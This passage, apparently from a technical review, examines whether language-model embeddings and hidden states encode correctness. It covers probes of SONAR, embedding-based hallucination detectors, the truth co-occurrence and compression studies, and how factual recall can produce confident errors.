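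SONAR's training objective does not reward truth. The model has to translate "The Earth is flat" as faithfully as "The Earth is round", and an encoder that moved the false sentence towards the true one would translate it worse. The embeddings do reflect many small changes, such as a different number, but a changed number counts as a mistake only because it doesn't match the paired text. The same is true of SONAR's successor. *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) added code, mathematical expressions and wrong matches deliberately similar to the correct ones to the training data, but still trained the model to reproduce translations and place them close together.

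### What probes found in SONAR's embeddings

In 2025, two participants in ARENA, an AI safety training programme, spent about four days each on experiments with SONAR. One of them looked for information about correctness in the embeddings, reasoning that a text is easier to reconstruct if the model can tell that the text follows certain rules. For most domains, this participant embedded correct and incorrect examples, fitted a logistic regression to the embeddings, and measured its accuracy on a test set.

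| Domain | Correct examples | Incorrect examples | Test result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | Functions that run | Functions that fail, for instance by dividing by zero | 96% |
| Grammar | Ordinary sentences | The same sentences with the words jumbled | 93% |
| Addition | "The result of X + Y is Z", with the right Z | The same sentence with a random number | 76% |
| Subtraction and multiplication | Right answer | Wrong answer | Below chance |
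| Chess legality | Randomly generated legal games | Games with illegal moves inserted | Weak, rising with the number of illegal moves |
| Chess board state | No correct or incorrect class: the probe predicts facts such as whether White still has a queen | | No better than always guessing the more common answer |

For code, grammar and addition, the probes were only one to four percentage points more accurate on their training examples than on unseen ones, so they had not just memorised the training examples.

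The probe trained on English sentences also recognised jumbled sentences in other languages. The project's author took this as evidence that SONAR captures universal patterns of syntax. A simpler explanation is that SONAR's training pulls different languages into a shared space, so a direction found in one language, including a direction for unusual word order, should often work in another.

The chess result can also be explained without any knowledge of the rules. Suppose each illegal move has a 5% chance of producing a sequence odd enough for the probe to detect. The chance of detecting at least one of n such moves is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 5% for one move and 40% for ten. Accuracy would then rise with the number of illegal moves even if the vector held no information about where the pieces are. The failure to predict board state is consistent with this explanation.

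### The decoder efficiency hypothesis

The author proposed the "decoder efficiency hypothesis", that valid code may be easier to reconstruct than broken code. Valid structures follow consistent rules, which makes them more compressible, and the model probably develops shortcuts for common valid patterns. The correctness signal would then be a by-product of efficient encoding and decoding. The author also inferred that the signal is stronger for patterns that occur more often in training, because it was strong for code and ordinary language, weaker for arithmetic and weakest for chess.

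A text can compress well because it is common or because it follows a rule. An efficient code uses about −log₂ p bits for a text of probability p, so a text with a probability of 1/64 takes 6 bits, whether or not it is true. A rule for addition would reduce the number of bits even for a sum that never appeared in training. The hypothesis covers both cases, but only using the rule would amount to checking the sum.

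SONAR's fixed vector size weakens the compressibility explanation. Every vector has 1,024 numbers, so compressible text takes up no less space and could benefit only by being reconstructed more accurately. The project did not compare reconstruction accuracy for valid and broken text. A direct test would make that comparison, then check whether the probe still separates valid from broken text in pairs that the decoder reconstructs equally well. If it does, ease of reconstruction cannot be the whole explanation.

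The version trained to copy its input reconstructed sentences almost perfectly, so space in the vector was not especially scarce either. Duquenne and colleagues point out that a decoder can use its own model of language to restore information missing from the embedding. The decoder could therefore fill in ordinary text by itself, but the vector would need to record the oddities of broken text. This could produce a signal that a probe can read, but the signal would mark unusual text even when it is correct.

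### What the experiments would have needed

The project never measured or varied how often patterns appeared in SONAR's training data. It assumed that code was plentiful there, but Duquenne and colleagues describe the data as translation pairs that were human-translated, machine-generated or mined from existing text, and they don't list code as a component. The mined text may include some code, though probably much less than ordinary prose, so code, which gave the strongest result, may be one of the rarer domains. The ranking of domains is also hard to interpret because the incorrect examples differed in kind from one domain to the next. One control would be to count the relevant patterns in the training data and compare common and rare examples within a single domain, such as everyday and unusual sums. Controlled training experiments could go further by changing only how often a pattern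 appears.

Jumbled sentences have the same problem on a smaller scale, because shuffling creates pairs of neighbouring words that almost never occur together. A better test would use sentence pairs such as "The keys to the cabinet are here" and "The keys to the cabinet is here". The second is ungrammatical, but "cabinet is" is a common pair of words.

The 76% score on addition is weak evidence of arithmetic because the wrong answers were random. Suppose X and Y range from 0 to 99, and wrong answers are equally likely to be any number from 0 to 198. Correct sums cluster around 99, so a rule that looks only at Z and accepts anything from 50 to 148 would be right about 62% of the time. A rule that accepts any Z within 19 of the true sum would be right about 90% of the time, so a rough estimate of the sum would be enough to beat the probe. A control would use the correct answers to other sums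 as wrong answers, so that Z alone carries no information, and would include wrong answers that are off by only 1 or 10. However, a rough estimate should also beat chance on subtraction, so the failure there is puzzling unless the test set was small or its wrong answers were made differently.

The failing Python functions contained telltale operations such as division by zero, and a probe can learn to recognise an operation without following the program. This may be why working and failing functions separated clearly on a plot of the directions in which the embeddings varied most, before any probe was trained. Grammatical and jumbled sentences did not. The control is a pair of programs with identical contents in a different order:

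- `x = 0; x = 2; print(6 / x)`
- `x = 2; x = 0; print(6 / x)`

Only the second one crashes, and telling them apart requires keeping track of the value of x.

A classifier could also use text length as a shortcut. *SPARTA* (2025) found that one dimension of SONAR's embedding falls almost linearly with text length, with a correlation of −0.956 over 790 short texts. Shuffling a text's words barely changes its length, but adding a faulty operation or a random number may change it more. Researchers can match the lengths of correct and corrupted texts, or report how well a classifier does using length alone.

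The limits of linear probes could instead hide a signal. Suppose an embedding stored X, Y and Z as separate numbers. An answer is correct when X + Y − Z is zero, and wrong when it is positive or negative. A linear score can only rise or fall steadily with this difference, so a threshold can reject answers that are too large or answers that are too small, but not both. The failures on subtraction, multiplication and chess therefore don't prove that the information was missing. A small neural network might find it, but might also do the arithmetic itself. A cleaner control would be to embed "X + Y" without an answer and test whether a linear probe can recover the sum.

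These experiments show that SONAR's embeddings contain information about form, some of which transfers between languages. None clearly demonstrates verification. A frequency-driven signal is still the most likely explanation for the grammar results, but a probe that recognises particular operations would explain the code result just as well.

### Comparing a translation with its source

Embeddings have a better record at finding errors when there is a second text to compare with. In translation, a detector can embed both the source sentence and the translation and measure how similar the vectors are. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

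cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

It equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

*Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) was an early comparison of this with signals from inside the translation model. It used 3,415 German-to-English translations, including 323 that professional annotators had marked as hallucinations, meaning severe errors detached from the source. In the "fully detached" ones, the source supported none of the content. The table gives AUC.

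| Detector | What it measures | All hallucinations | Fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence log-probability | The model's confidence in its translation | 0.830 | 0.935 |
| ALTI | How much the source contributed to the translation | 0.849 | 0.987 |
| LASER | Similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.794 | 0.912 |
| LaBSE | Similarity of sentence embeddings | 0.917 | 0.985 |

The ALTI score uses the model's internals to measure how much each output token depended on the source tokens. It matched LaBSE on fully detached hallucinations but did much worse on the whole set, which included partial ones. Dale and colleagues attribute the gap between LaBSE and LASER to LaBSE's training on ranking translations, which encourages it to order them by the severity of their errors. Both encoders missed most of the less severe errors.

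Because the score depends on the source, a fluent English sentence does not score well just for being plausible. This check can reveal that a translation is about friendly staff when the source describes the view from a window, but it is coarse and will often miss a wrong detail. By contrast, *Fact over Fiction* (2026), on Sinhala-to-English translation, notes that log-probability often reflects what is likely in the target language instead of faithfulness to the source. Even so, on the multilingual benchmark *HalOmi* (2023), log-probability was on average the most robust detector of hallucinations across translation directions.

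*HalOmi* also tested a detector built on SONAR, which did as well as the best alternatives for languages with plenty of data and better than them for languages with little. This detector, BLASER 2.0-QE, learns from human ratings instead of relying on cosine similarity alone. As *SeamlessM4T* (2023) describes it, the input to a small neural network is

[s ; t ; s ⊙ t ; |s − t|]

where s and t are the normalised embeddings of the source and the translation, s ⊙ t multiplies them number by number, and |s − t| gives the size of each difference. The network predicts how well a human rater would say the translation preserves the meaning. On text translations its scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human ratings. A cosine score that also had access to a reference translation reached 0.49. The embeddings thus contained usable information about errors that plain similarity missed, but extracting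 it took tens of thousands of human ratings.

The method is still in use. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) converts the BLASER score into a hallucination score, 1 − BLASER/5, and uses a threshold to collect bad translations for training. According to *Omnilingual MT* (2026), a successor, BLASER 3, raised the average correlation with human judgments from 0.44 to 0.55 on a newer benchmark. The correlation was 0.65 for translations into English but only 0.46 for translations out of English. Its developers suspect that the embeddings generalise less well to translations because these contain errors, while source sentences are well formed. If so, the embeddings are less reliable for flawed translations, which are the ones an error detector is meant to catch.

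### Comparing an answer with retrieved documents

Many systems search for relevant documents and have a language model answer from them. A similarity score could in principle catch answers that the documents don't support. Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested this by combining three scores: the embedding distance between answer and document, the output of a model trained to predict whether one text implies another, and the share of words in the answer with no close match in the document. Sinha set the threshold to catch about 95% of hallucinations and counted how many faithful answers the combined score also flagged.

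| Test set | Source of the hallucinations | Faithful answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answers swapped in from other questions | 0% |
| WikiBio | Biographies written by GPT-3 | 50% |
| RAGTruth | Several models, on three kinds of task | 88% |
| HaluEval | Errors written by ChatGPT | 100% |

Swapped answers were easy to detect because their content was far from the document. They scored 0.49 on average, compared with 0.11 for faithful answers. On HaluEval, the averages were 0.33 and 0.30. In a sample of 30 HaluEval errors, Sinha classed 87% as subtle rewordings or inferences that stay close to the source. A detector tested only on swapped answers would therefore look perfect but fail on realistic errors. Similarly, testing a probe on random sums can overstate how well it works on arithmetic.

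The results are less clear-cut than the paper's title. When Sinha relaxed the HaluEval threshold to catch 67% of hallucinations, the combination flagged about 78% of faithful answers, which is worse than flagging answers at random. An uninformative score would flag both groups at about the same rate, so some other difference between them, such as length or style, may have pushed the score in the wrong direction. The WikiBio figure rests on very few biographies without hallucinations, since 92% of the 238 contained them. Sinha also describes the WikiBio scores as reversed compared with HaluEval, but hallucinations had the higher average score on both.

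Sinha concludes that embedding checks become less effective as models improve and their errors grow more plausible. The false alarm rates on RAGTruth don't support this trend. They were 89% for OpenAI's models, 86% for Llama 2 and 88% for Mistral. The experiments tested only similarity scores, not probes trained on the embeddings, and BLASER shows that a trained network can extract more information from embeddings than cosine similarity does.

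For comparison, Sinha gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the document and the answer and asked whether the answer was faithful. It caught 67% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 7% of faithful answers. At the same detection rate, the similarity scores produced about eleven times as many false alarms. A model that could compare individual claims could therefore detect at least some of the errors from the text.

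### Agreement between repeated answers

When there is no source to compare with, another approach is to ask the model the same question several times. If it is guessing, its answers should vary. *CHECKEMBED* (Besta, Paleari and colleagues, 2024) samples k answers independently, embeds each whole answer as one vector, and computes the cosine similarity of every pair, so ten answers give 45 pairs. A mean similarity above 0.9 with a standard deviation below 0.05 indicates a reliable answer.

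The researchers tested CheckEmbed on GPT-3 biographies whose sentences human annotators had rated for accuracy. Its scores had a rank correlation of up to 0.76 with the ratings. The best version of SelfCheckGPT, an earlier method that compares answers sentence by sentence, reached 0.74 and took more than 30 times as long. Small factual errors were harder to detect. When the researchers had a model write summaries of legal texts with 1 to 10 deliberate mistakes, CheckEmbed's scores became clearly lower only after about five mistakes, although one mistake was enough to lower them clearly for scientific descriptions.

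Semantic entropy groups the answers by meaning instead of averaging their similarities. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one. If p(c) is the share of answers in group c, then

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) ln p(c)

The result is zero when all the answers mean the same thing and 3.4 when 30 answers all mean different things. *SEReDeEP* (2025) describes a related method called INSIDE, which skips the grouping and measures how widely the answers spread out in embedding space, using the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix.

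All of these scores depend on how concentrated the model's answers are, and a model can be consistently wrong. Mistral gave the wrong town, Caerleon, in 29 of its 30 answers to the question about the Welsh World Heritage Site. The semantic entropy of those answers is only 0.15, close to complete agreement. If the model gives a particular wrong answer with probability p, then k independent samples will all repeat it with probability pᵏ. With p = 29/30, ten samples would all be Caerleon about 71% of the time. CheckEmbed would then treat the error as reliable because all ten answers have the same meaning.

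Agreement between samples catches errors that come from guessing but misses those that come from a strong, mistaken association. Taking more samples doesn't solve this, because it only gives a more precise estimate of what the model tends to say. It can also count against a correct answer. If a model is right 60% of the time, ten samples will all be right only 0.6% of the time, so a rule that requires all ten to agree would nearly always flag the correct answer.

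## Why training separates correct from incorrect text

Training teaches a language model only to predict the next token, so the model should come to represent correctness only if doing so improves its predictions. Two recent studies examine when this happens by training small models on artificial text, where the researchers control what counts as correct and how often errors occur. The first looks for a correctness signal in the models' hidden states, and the second measures how much probability the models give to correct and incorrect answers.

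### The truth co-occurrence hypothesis

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. If this holds, a model that detects a false statement can better predict the text that follows. For example, "and that the Earth is flat" becomes more likely after a sentence calling the moon landing a hoax.

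*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) hypothesises something closely related, that models group sources with shared features into personas, which help them tell true statements from false ones. A model might recognise a truthful persona by its style, such as the formal tone of an encyclopedia. Truth co-occurrence doesn't require a cue like this, because the truth of one statement is itself evidence about whether the next is true.

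As evidence that falsehoods cluster, Ravfogel and colleagues used a collection of articles with labelled events. They kept the 71,274 events labelled as certainly having happened or certainly not having happened, and 2.09% of these were labelled as not having happened. If such events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both have that label about 0.044% of the time (0.0209²). The actual figure was 0.090%, about twice as high.

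Ravfogel and colleagues describe these as false assertions in news articles, but the documents come from Wikipedia and the labels do not mark false assertions. *MAVEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020) collected the documents, and *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) added the labels. Annotators for *MAVEN-FACT* were told to judge from the text alone whether an event happened. In one example, a driver brakes but is "unable to stop in time". The label for "stop" is "certainly did not happen", although the sentence may be true. The count therefore shows that denied events cluster, not that false claims do. The hypothesis remains plausible, since some websites are much less reliable than others, but these figures do not test it. The experiments that follow build the clustering into the training data, so they do not depend on these figures.

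### What one hidden bit is worth

Each training example has the form x y x′ y′, where x and x′ are subjects and y and y′ are attributes. A true example might be "The capital of France – Paris – Churchill's nationality – British". With probability ρ, both attributes are correct. Otherwise the generator draws both at random from all possible attributes. One hidden bit, T, therefore determines whether the whole example is reliable.

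Suppose there are A possible attributes, where A is very large, and the model has memorised the correct one for every subject. It must now predict y′. A token predicted with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode efficiently.

- **Without using T**, the best the model can do is give the correct attribute a probability of about ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over all A attributes. A true example then costs log₂(1/ρ) bits, and a false one costs log₂ A + log₂(1/(1 − ρ)).
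- **Using T**, the model predicts the correct attribute with certainty in a true example, which costs nothing. In a false example it spreads its probability evenly, which costs log₂ A.

Subtracting the second set of costs from the first, and weighting by how often each kind of example occurs, gives the average saving:

H(ρ) = ρ log₂(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log₂(1/(1 − ρ))

This is the binary entropy of ρ, the uncertainty in a yes-or-no outcome that has probability ρ.

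| Share of true examples (ρ) | Bits saved on a true example | Bits saved on a false example | Average saving, H(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

The bit lowers average loss most when true and false examples are equally common. When 99% of examples are true (ρ = 0.99), the average reduction is small, and about four-fifths of it comes from the 1% that are false.

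The model can work out T in time to use it for predicting y′, because y comes first. If y differs from the memorised attribute of x, the example must be false. If y matches, the example is almost certainly true, since a random draw would match with probability only 1/A.

### How a match becomes a readable signal

To see how a model might compute this bit, Ravfogel and colleagues analysed a network with a single attention layer. At each position, the layer averages contributions from all the tokens so far and adds the result to the current token's vector. A learned matrix determines what each token contributes. After training, a subject contributes its stored attribute minus itself, and an attribute contributes its matching subject minus itself. If all the weights equal 1, the contributions of a true and a false pair add up as follows:

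France, Paris: (Paris − France) + (France − Paris) = 0

France, Rome: (Paris − France) + (Italy − Rome) = Paris − France + Italy − Rome

In the true pair, the stored and observed attributes cancel. In the false pair, four terms remain, so the vector is longer.

A linear probe can't yet detect this difference. The vectors for the true pairs France–Paris and Italy–Rome have the same sum as the vectors for the false pairs France–Rome and Italy–Paris. The probe's scores before the function σ must therefore have the same total for the true pairs as for the false pairs, so no threshold can have both true pairs above it and both false pairs below it.

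The next step, normalization, solves the problem by dividing each vector by its length. Besides the contributions above, the vector contains the current token's own embedding and a marker for its position, each of length 1 and at right angles to everything else. For France–Paris, only these two parts remain, so the vector's length is √2 and division shrinks the position marker to 1/√2, or 0.71. For France–Rome, averaging over two tokens halves each of the four leftover terms, so the squared length is 1 + 1 + 4 × ¼ = 3 and the marker shrinks to 1/√3, or 0.58. The marker's length is 0.71 for every true pair and 0.58 for every false pair, so a probe could separate them by checking whether it is above 0.64.

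Normalization also makes the signal useful for prediction. Dividing by a smaller length leaves larger numbers, which produce a more confident prediction of the second attribute. After a true pair, the network ranks the second subject's stored attribute highest, but after a false pair, the two subjects' stored attributes tie for the highest score, so the prediction is less certain.

### Memorisation first, then truth

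Ravfogel and colleagues then trained a fuller version, in which the network also learned its embeddings and what to attend to. The training data had 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99% of the examples were true. Within about 1,000 batches, the network had memorised the facts, but it also gave the stored attribute a probability near 1 in false examples, where this was nearly always wrong. A linear signal for truth appeared abruptly, but only after about 7,500 batches, or around a million examples. At roughly the same time, the network became less confident in the stored attribute in false examples. A probe could read the signal after normalization but not before.

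Memorisation may come before the truth signal because it reduces the loss much more. Guessing among 512 attributes gives a loss of 9 bits, and memorisation removes almost all of it in a true example. Encoding whether the example is true then lowers the loss by only another 0.08 bits on average. The signal also appeared later when a higher share of examples were true, but it still appeared when only one in a thousand was false.

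Without false examples, the fuller network never developed the signal. The simpler network did, because its fixed attention always included the first pair in the average. When the simpler network could learn its attention too, it soon stopped attending to the first pair, which didn't help predict the second. A network that learns its attention therefore seems to need at least some false text to develop the signal.

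### Evidence from larger models

The same sequence appeared when the researchers trained small transformers on English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts and altered versions of them. They paired the sentences so that both were true or both were false. By the end of training, the final layer separated true sentences from false ones almost perfectly. Each model learned only one type of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment did not test whether a signal learned from one type applies to another.

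Tests on existing models were less direct. When Llama 3 8B completed a sentence about which language a person speaks, the correct answer was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences of the same kind than after two true ones. The researchers also added a multiple of the difference-of-means direction for true and false sentences to the model's hidden states at layer 11, which tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. The direction therefore affects what the model predicts, as the theory requires. The drop after false sentences is weaker evidence, because a model that only imitates the pattern of its context would show it too.

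The two phases were much less distinct in Pythia-6.9B, whose developers released copies saved throughout training. The researchers measured how often the model completed a fact correctly and how accurately a probe detected whether the preceding statements were true.

| Training step | Facts completed correctly | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.76 |
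| 80,000 | 82% | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.83 |

Both measures rose together for most of training, perhaps because new facts keep appearing in a real model's training data. Ravfogel and colleagues found no evidence that normalization creates the separation in Pythia, where the signal built up gradually over many layers. They therefore present their mechanism as one way a truth signal can arise, and probably not the only one.

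### "True" means frequent

In these experiments, the "true" attribute is the one that most often follows a subject in training. If the generator had paired France with Rome in 99% of examples, the same network would treat Rome as true and Paris as false. The network compares each claim with its own stored associations, not with the facts, so the resulting signal reflects how often a pairing appeared in training.

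However, this signal reflects how often words appear together rather than how rare each word is. For the one-layer network, every attribute is equally common overall, so "Rome" is no rarer than "Paris", and only its combination with "France" is unusual. Matching true and false statements for word frequency would therefore not remove this signal from a test set.

### Giving right and wrong answers equal frequency

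In Ravfogel and colleagues' experiments, the correct attribute was also the frequent one, so they could not test whether training favours correct text for reasons other than frequency. Krestnikov (2026), in *Compression Favors Consistency, Not Truth*, separated correctness from frequency by making correct and incorrect answers equally common. The main experiments used 5,000 maths problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. For example, 3(2x + 5) − 4x simplifies to 2x + 15, but the incorrect version might give 2x + 11. Krestnikov trained models with 3.5 million to 86 million parameters from scratch on these texts.

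The errors were either random, changing a step unpredictably, or consistent, following one false rule for each type of problem, such as a(b + c) = ab + c.

To measure preference, Krestnikov listed every wrong answer that the error generator could have produced for a problem and calculated

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + P(wrong₁) + P(wrong₂) + …]

where P is the probability the model gives to an answer. Half the training texts for each problem were correct. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give half its probability to the correct answer and half to the wrong answers together, so its share would be exactly 50%, however the wrong half was divided.

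With random errors, the 86-million-parameter model had a share of 59.0%. A second corpus, in which each problem appeared only once with either a correct or an incorrect solution, gave 59.4%. With consistent errors, there was no such preference. The share was 50.1% on the second corpus, and models of all sizes scored between 46.7% and 49.3% on the first corpus when the correct and incorrect answers had the same length.

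The results for smaller models are harder to interpret. On the first corpus with random errors, models with 3.5, 12 and 26 million parameters had shares of only 18.6%, 31.6% and 44.1%. These low shares could reflect weak maths rather than a preference for wrong answers. As a control, Krestnikov trained models on the same kind of problems with no errors, where the share should be 100%. The largest model reached 99.7%, but the smallest reached only 64.1% because it could not do the maths well enough to avoid giving probability to wrong answers.

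### Why pairwise tests exaggerate

A more common test gives the model one correct and one incorrect answer and counts how often the correct one is more probable. On this test, the 86-million-parameter model trained with random errors scored 87.4%, which is 37 points above chance, whereas its share was only 9 points above chance.

Most of the difference arises because the wrong answers split their probability. Suppose a model gives 50% of its probability to the correct answer and 5% to each of ten wrong ones. It has no overall preference between correct and wrong answers, yet the correct answer wins every pairwise comparison, 50% to 5%. Even a model that gives 80% of its probability to the ten wrong answers, or 8% to each, gets a perfect pairwise score, because the correct answer's 20% is still higher than 8%.

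Krestnikov's experiments show the effect when the generator picks one of N false rules at random for each problem. The results are for the smallest model.

| Number of false rules | Pairwise accuracy | Share for the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46.6% | 47.9% |
| 2 | 77.6% | 47.8% |
| 3 | 82.8% | 41.8% |
| 5 | 84.8% | 41.9% |
| 10 | 88.3% | 38.7% |

Pairwise accuracy nearly doubled as the number of rules rose from one to ten, but the share fell. This kind of test can therefore suggest a growing preference for truth when the model is only spreading its errors over more rules.

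Splitting still affects what a model writes, because the correct answer can be the most probable single answer even when the wrong answers are more probable in total. When the 86-million-parameter models wrote their own solutions, those trained with random errors factored 70% of expressions correctly, compared with 38% for those trained with consistent errors. For differentiation, the figures were 80% and 57%. Random errors in training data seem to reduce a model's accuracy less than the same number of consistent errors.

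### Preference beyond frequency

The share of 59.0% is modest but higher than expected from frequency. The gap persisted when wrong answers outnumbered correct ones. With K random errors for every correct solution, a model that followed frequency would have a share of 1/(K + 1).

| Wrong solutions per correct one | Share predicted by frequency | Measured share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 56.3% |
| 2 | 33.3% | 44.9% |
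| 4 | 20% | 36.1% |

The first row differs from the earlier 59.0% because this comparison filtered problems less strictly. Restricting the comparison to answers of equal length reduced the excess in the last two rows to 7.6 and 11.4 points.

Another explanation is possible, because the formula ignores any probability given to answers outside the list. Suppose a model gives 50% to the correct answer, 35% to listed errors and 15% to garbled answers that the generator would never produce. The correct answer's share is then 50/85, or 59%, although the model gives it no more probability than frequency would. The error-free control does not test for this, since it measures only the probability that the correct answer loses to the listed errors.

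The effect also depends on the model. Krestnikov tested larger models on problems absent from their training data. With random errors, two Qwen3-style models with 418 and 474 million parameters had shares of 56.8% and 54.9%. A GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters averaged only 51.2% over two training runs (52.3% and 50.1%), and Krestnikov considers the result inconclusive. With consistent errors, all three models stayed close to 50%.

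### When falsehood is consistent

If wrong answers all follow the same rule, the model tends to favor whichever rule is more common in the training data, the correct one or the wrong one. When Krestnikov reduced the proportion of correct solutions from 50% to 40%, 30% and 20% in a series of small models, pairwise accuracy fell from 47% to 28%, 15% and 10%. Splitting cannot distort these figures, because each problem has only one wrong answer.

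Evidence against a false rule did not always help. In an early version of the study, Krestnikov added observations to problems that used the rule a × b = a × (b − 1). For example, one text predicted 10 × 5 = 40 and then reported a count of 50 items. Pairwise accuracy on problems without observations stayed at about 49%. The rule's answer is always too low by exactly a, so the model could learn the discrepancy as another regularity.

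Building checks into the problems worked better. When a later step depended on verifying the result in a different way, pairwise accuracy rose to 71% for the smallest model and 61% for the largest, although the errors still followed consistent rules. Krestnikov did not measure the share in this experiment, so it is uncertain how much of the gain is a real preference.

Consistent errors usually remove the advantage of correct answers, but one version of a separate experiment was an exception. It used a single consistent false rule, and the correct answer's share was still above 50% at every model size, from 62.6% for the smallest model to 55.6% for the largest.

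### The compression explanation

Krestnikov first explained the results by compression, an idea similar to the decoder efficiency hypothesis for sentence embeddings. Correct mathematics follows a few general rules, while each random error needs its own description. However, a single false rule is as short as the correct one. On this account, training favours whichever system has the shorter description, so it favours correct mathematics only when the errors follow no consistent rule.

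The account predicts that correct answers gain a larger advantage as the false system becomes more complex. The first version of the study appeared to confirm this, because pairwise accuracy rose with the number of false rules, but the share did not rise. In another experiment, Krestnikov compared false systems at four levels of complexity. For the 86-million-parameter model, the shares were 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, so the correct answer's advantage did not grow with complexity.

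Measuring compressibility directly gave no better support for a graded effect. Krestnikov compressed the correct and incorrect answers with gzip, a standard compression program, and compared the difference with pairwise accuracy in nine conditions. The rank correlation was 0.67, but splitting had inflated several of the accuracies. When he used the share instead of accuracy for the five conditions with different numbers of rules, the correlation was −0.90, though five points are too few to establish a reversal. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim of a graded effect and now uses compression only to interpret the contrast between random and consistent errors.

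A later experiment points to a different factor, whether the model can predict the error. Each wrong answer to a × b was the correct product plus one of ten fixed amounts, and a digit of the problem determined which amount, so the errors varied but followed a learnable pattern. For models with 418 million parameters or more, the correct answer's share fell below 50%, whereas with random errors it had been above 50% at 418 and 474 million. When the amount depended on two or three digits, the models learned the pattern less well and the share returned to about 50%.

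This suggests that correct answers gain an advantage when a model can't predict which error is coming, however complex the errors are. The result isn't conclusive, because the corpora with random and predictable errors contained different problems, and the models may have been worse at the underlying arithmetic in one of them. Even with a share below 50%, a model can give the correct answer more probability than the particular error used in training. At 474 million parameters, the correct answer had about 65% of the probability when compared with that error alone.

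### Implications for error detectors

Krestnikov measured only output probabilities, so the study does not show what a probe of hidden states would find. Ravfogel and colleagues did examine hidden states, but only for data in which truth and frequency coincide. Together, the two studies show that a correctness signal can arise from the statistics of text alone. They also suggest that training sometimes favours correct answers more than their frequency would predict, at least in mathematics and when the errors are unpredictable.

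Neither result shows that a model can identify which text is correct when the false text is consistent. If many training passages follow the same false rule, a model could still benefit from representing whether a passage follows that rule or the correct one. A probe trained with correctness labels might then separate the two kinds of passage perfectly. But only the labels would mark one kind as correct, and the same probe could fail on another subject where the false rule was different.

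A detector that relies on such a signal should do best on isolated mistakes that conflict with most of the training text, and worst on errors that the training text repeats or makes easy to predict, including some wrong answers about popular subjects.

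## Factual errors that look like correct recall

A wrong answer about a well-known person can come from the same internal process as a right one. An error detector then has little information for telling them apart, because the model's hidden states mostly reflect the process and not whether the answer is correct.

### How a model recalls a fact

Each layer of a language model has two parts. An attention sublayer brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP sublayer, a small neural network, transforms each token's vector separately. The layer adds both results to the hidden state:

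new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + MLP output

Only attention moves information between tokens, so researchers can trace how a fact moves through a model by blocking attention and seeing what changes. In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) did this with two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. For each model, they used about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" ("Apple"). Their results suggest that recall has three steps.

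The model first adds related information to the hidden state of the subject's last token, in its early layers. When this hidden state was converted into a ranking of words, the top words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, almost half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. Removing the output of the early MLP sublayers cut that share by about 88%, while removing the attention output cut it by less than 30%.

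Attention then moves the information to the last token of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word. Information about the relation ("is owned by") arrives before information about the subject. Blocking attention to the subject in a band of middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

In the third step, the model reads out the attribute that fits the relation. For 68% of GPT-2's prompts, the final answer was the top word in the output of at least one attention sublayer at the last token. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention was selecting it from many candidates rather than just copying the top one.

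None of these steps checks the answer against anything else. If the model's strongest association for a subject and relation is false, the same three steps should produce a false answer. But Geva and colleagues studied only correct completions, so their experiments could not show whether errors are produced this way.

### Two kinds of wrong answer

Cheang and colleagues looked for this route in errors made by Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They took 12,293 facts about people from Wikidata, a public database, and asked each model for a person's father, mother, spouse or date of birth. A program compared each answer with the database entry, and another language model judged the answers that did not match.

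The researchers then blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m), where m = (p + q)/2

Here p and q are the probabilities of a token before and after the blocking. The divergence is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the two distributions have no tokens in common. If a model gives one name all the probability before the blocking and splits it evenly between that name and another afterward, the divergence is about 0.31.

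The cutoff was the average divergence for the model's correct answers. Wrong answers above it counted as associated hallucinations, which rely on something the model has learned about the subject, and the other wrong answers counted as unassociated hallucinations.

| | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 3,506 (29%) | 3,354 (27%) |
| Associated hallucinations | 1,406 (11%) | 1,284 (10%) |
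| Unassociated hallucinations | 7,381 (60%) | 7,655 (62%) |

In Llama, the subject's hidden states had about the same norm for associated errors as for correct answers, but up to 5% smaller norms in the middle layers for unassociated errors. The difference was larger at the last token. By layer 25, the average cosine similarity between the last token's hidden states was about 0.2 for two correct answers or two associated errors, but about 0.5 for two unassociated errors. The prompts used only four templates, so these hidden states stay similar unless the subject adds something specific.

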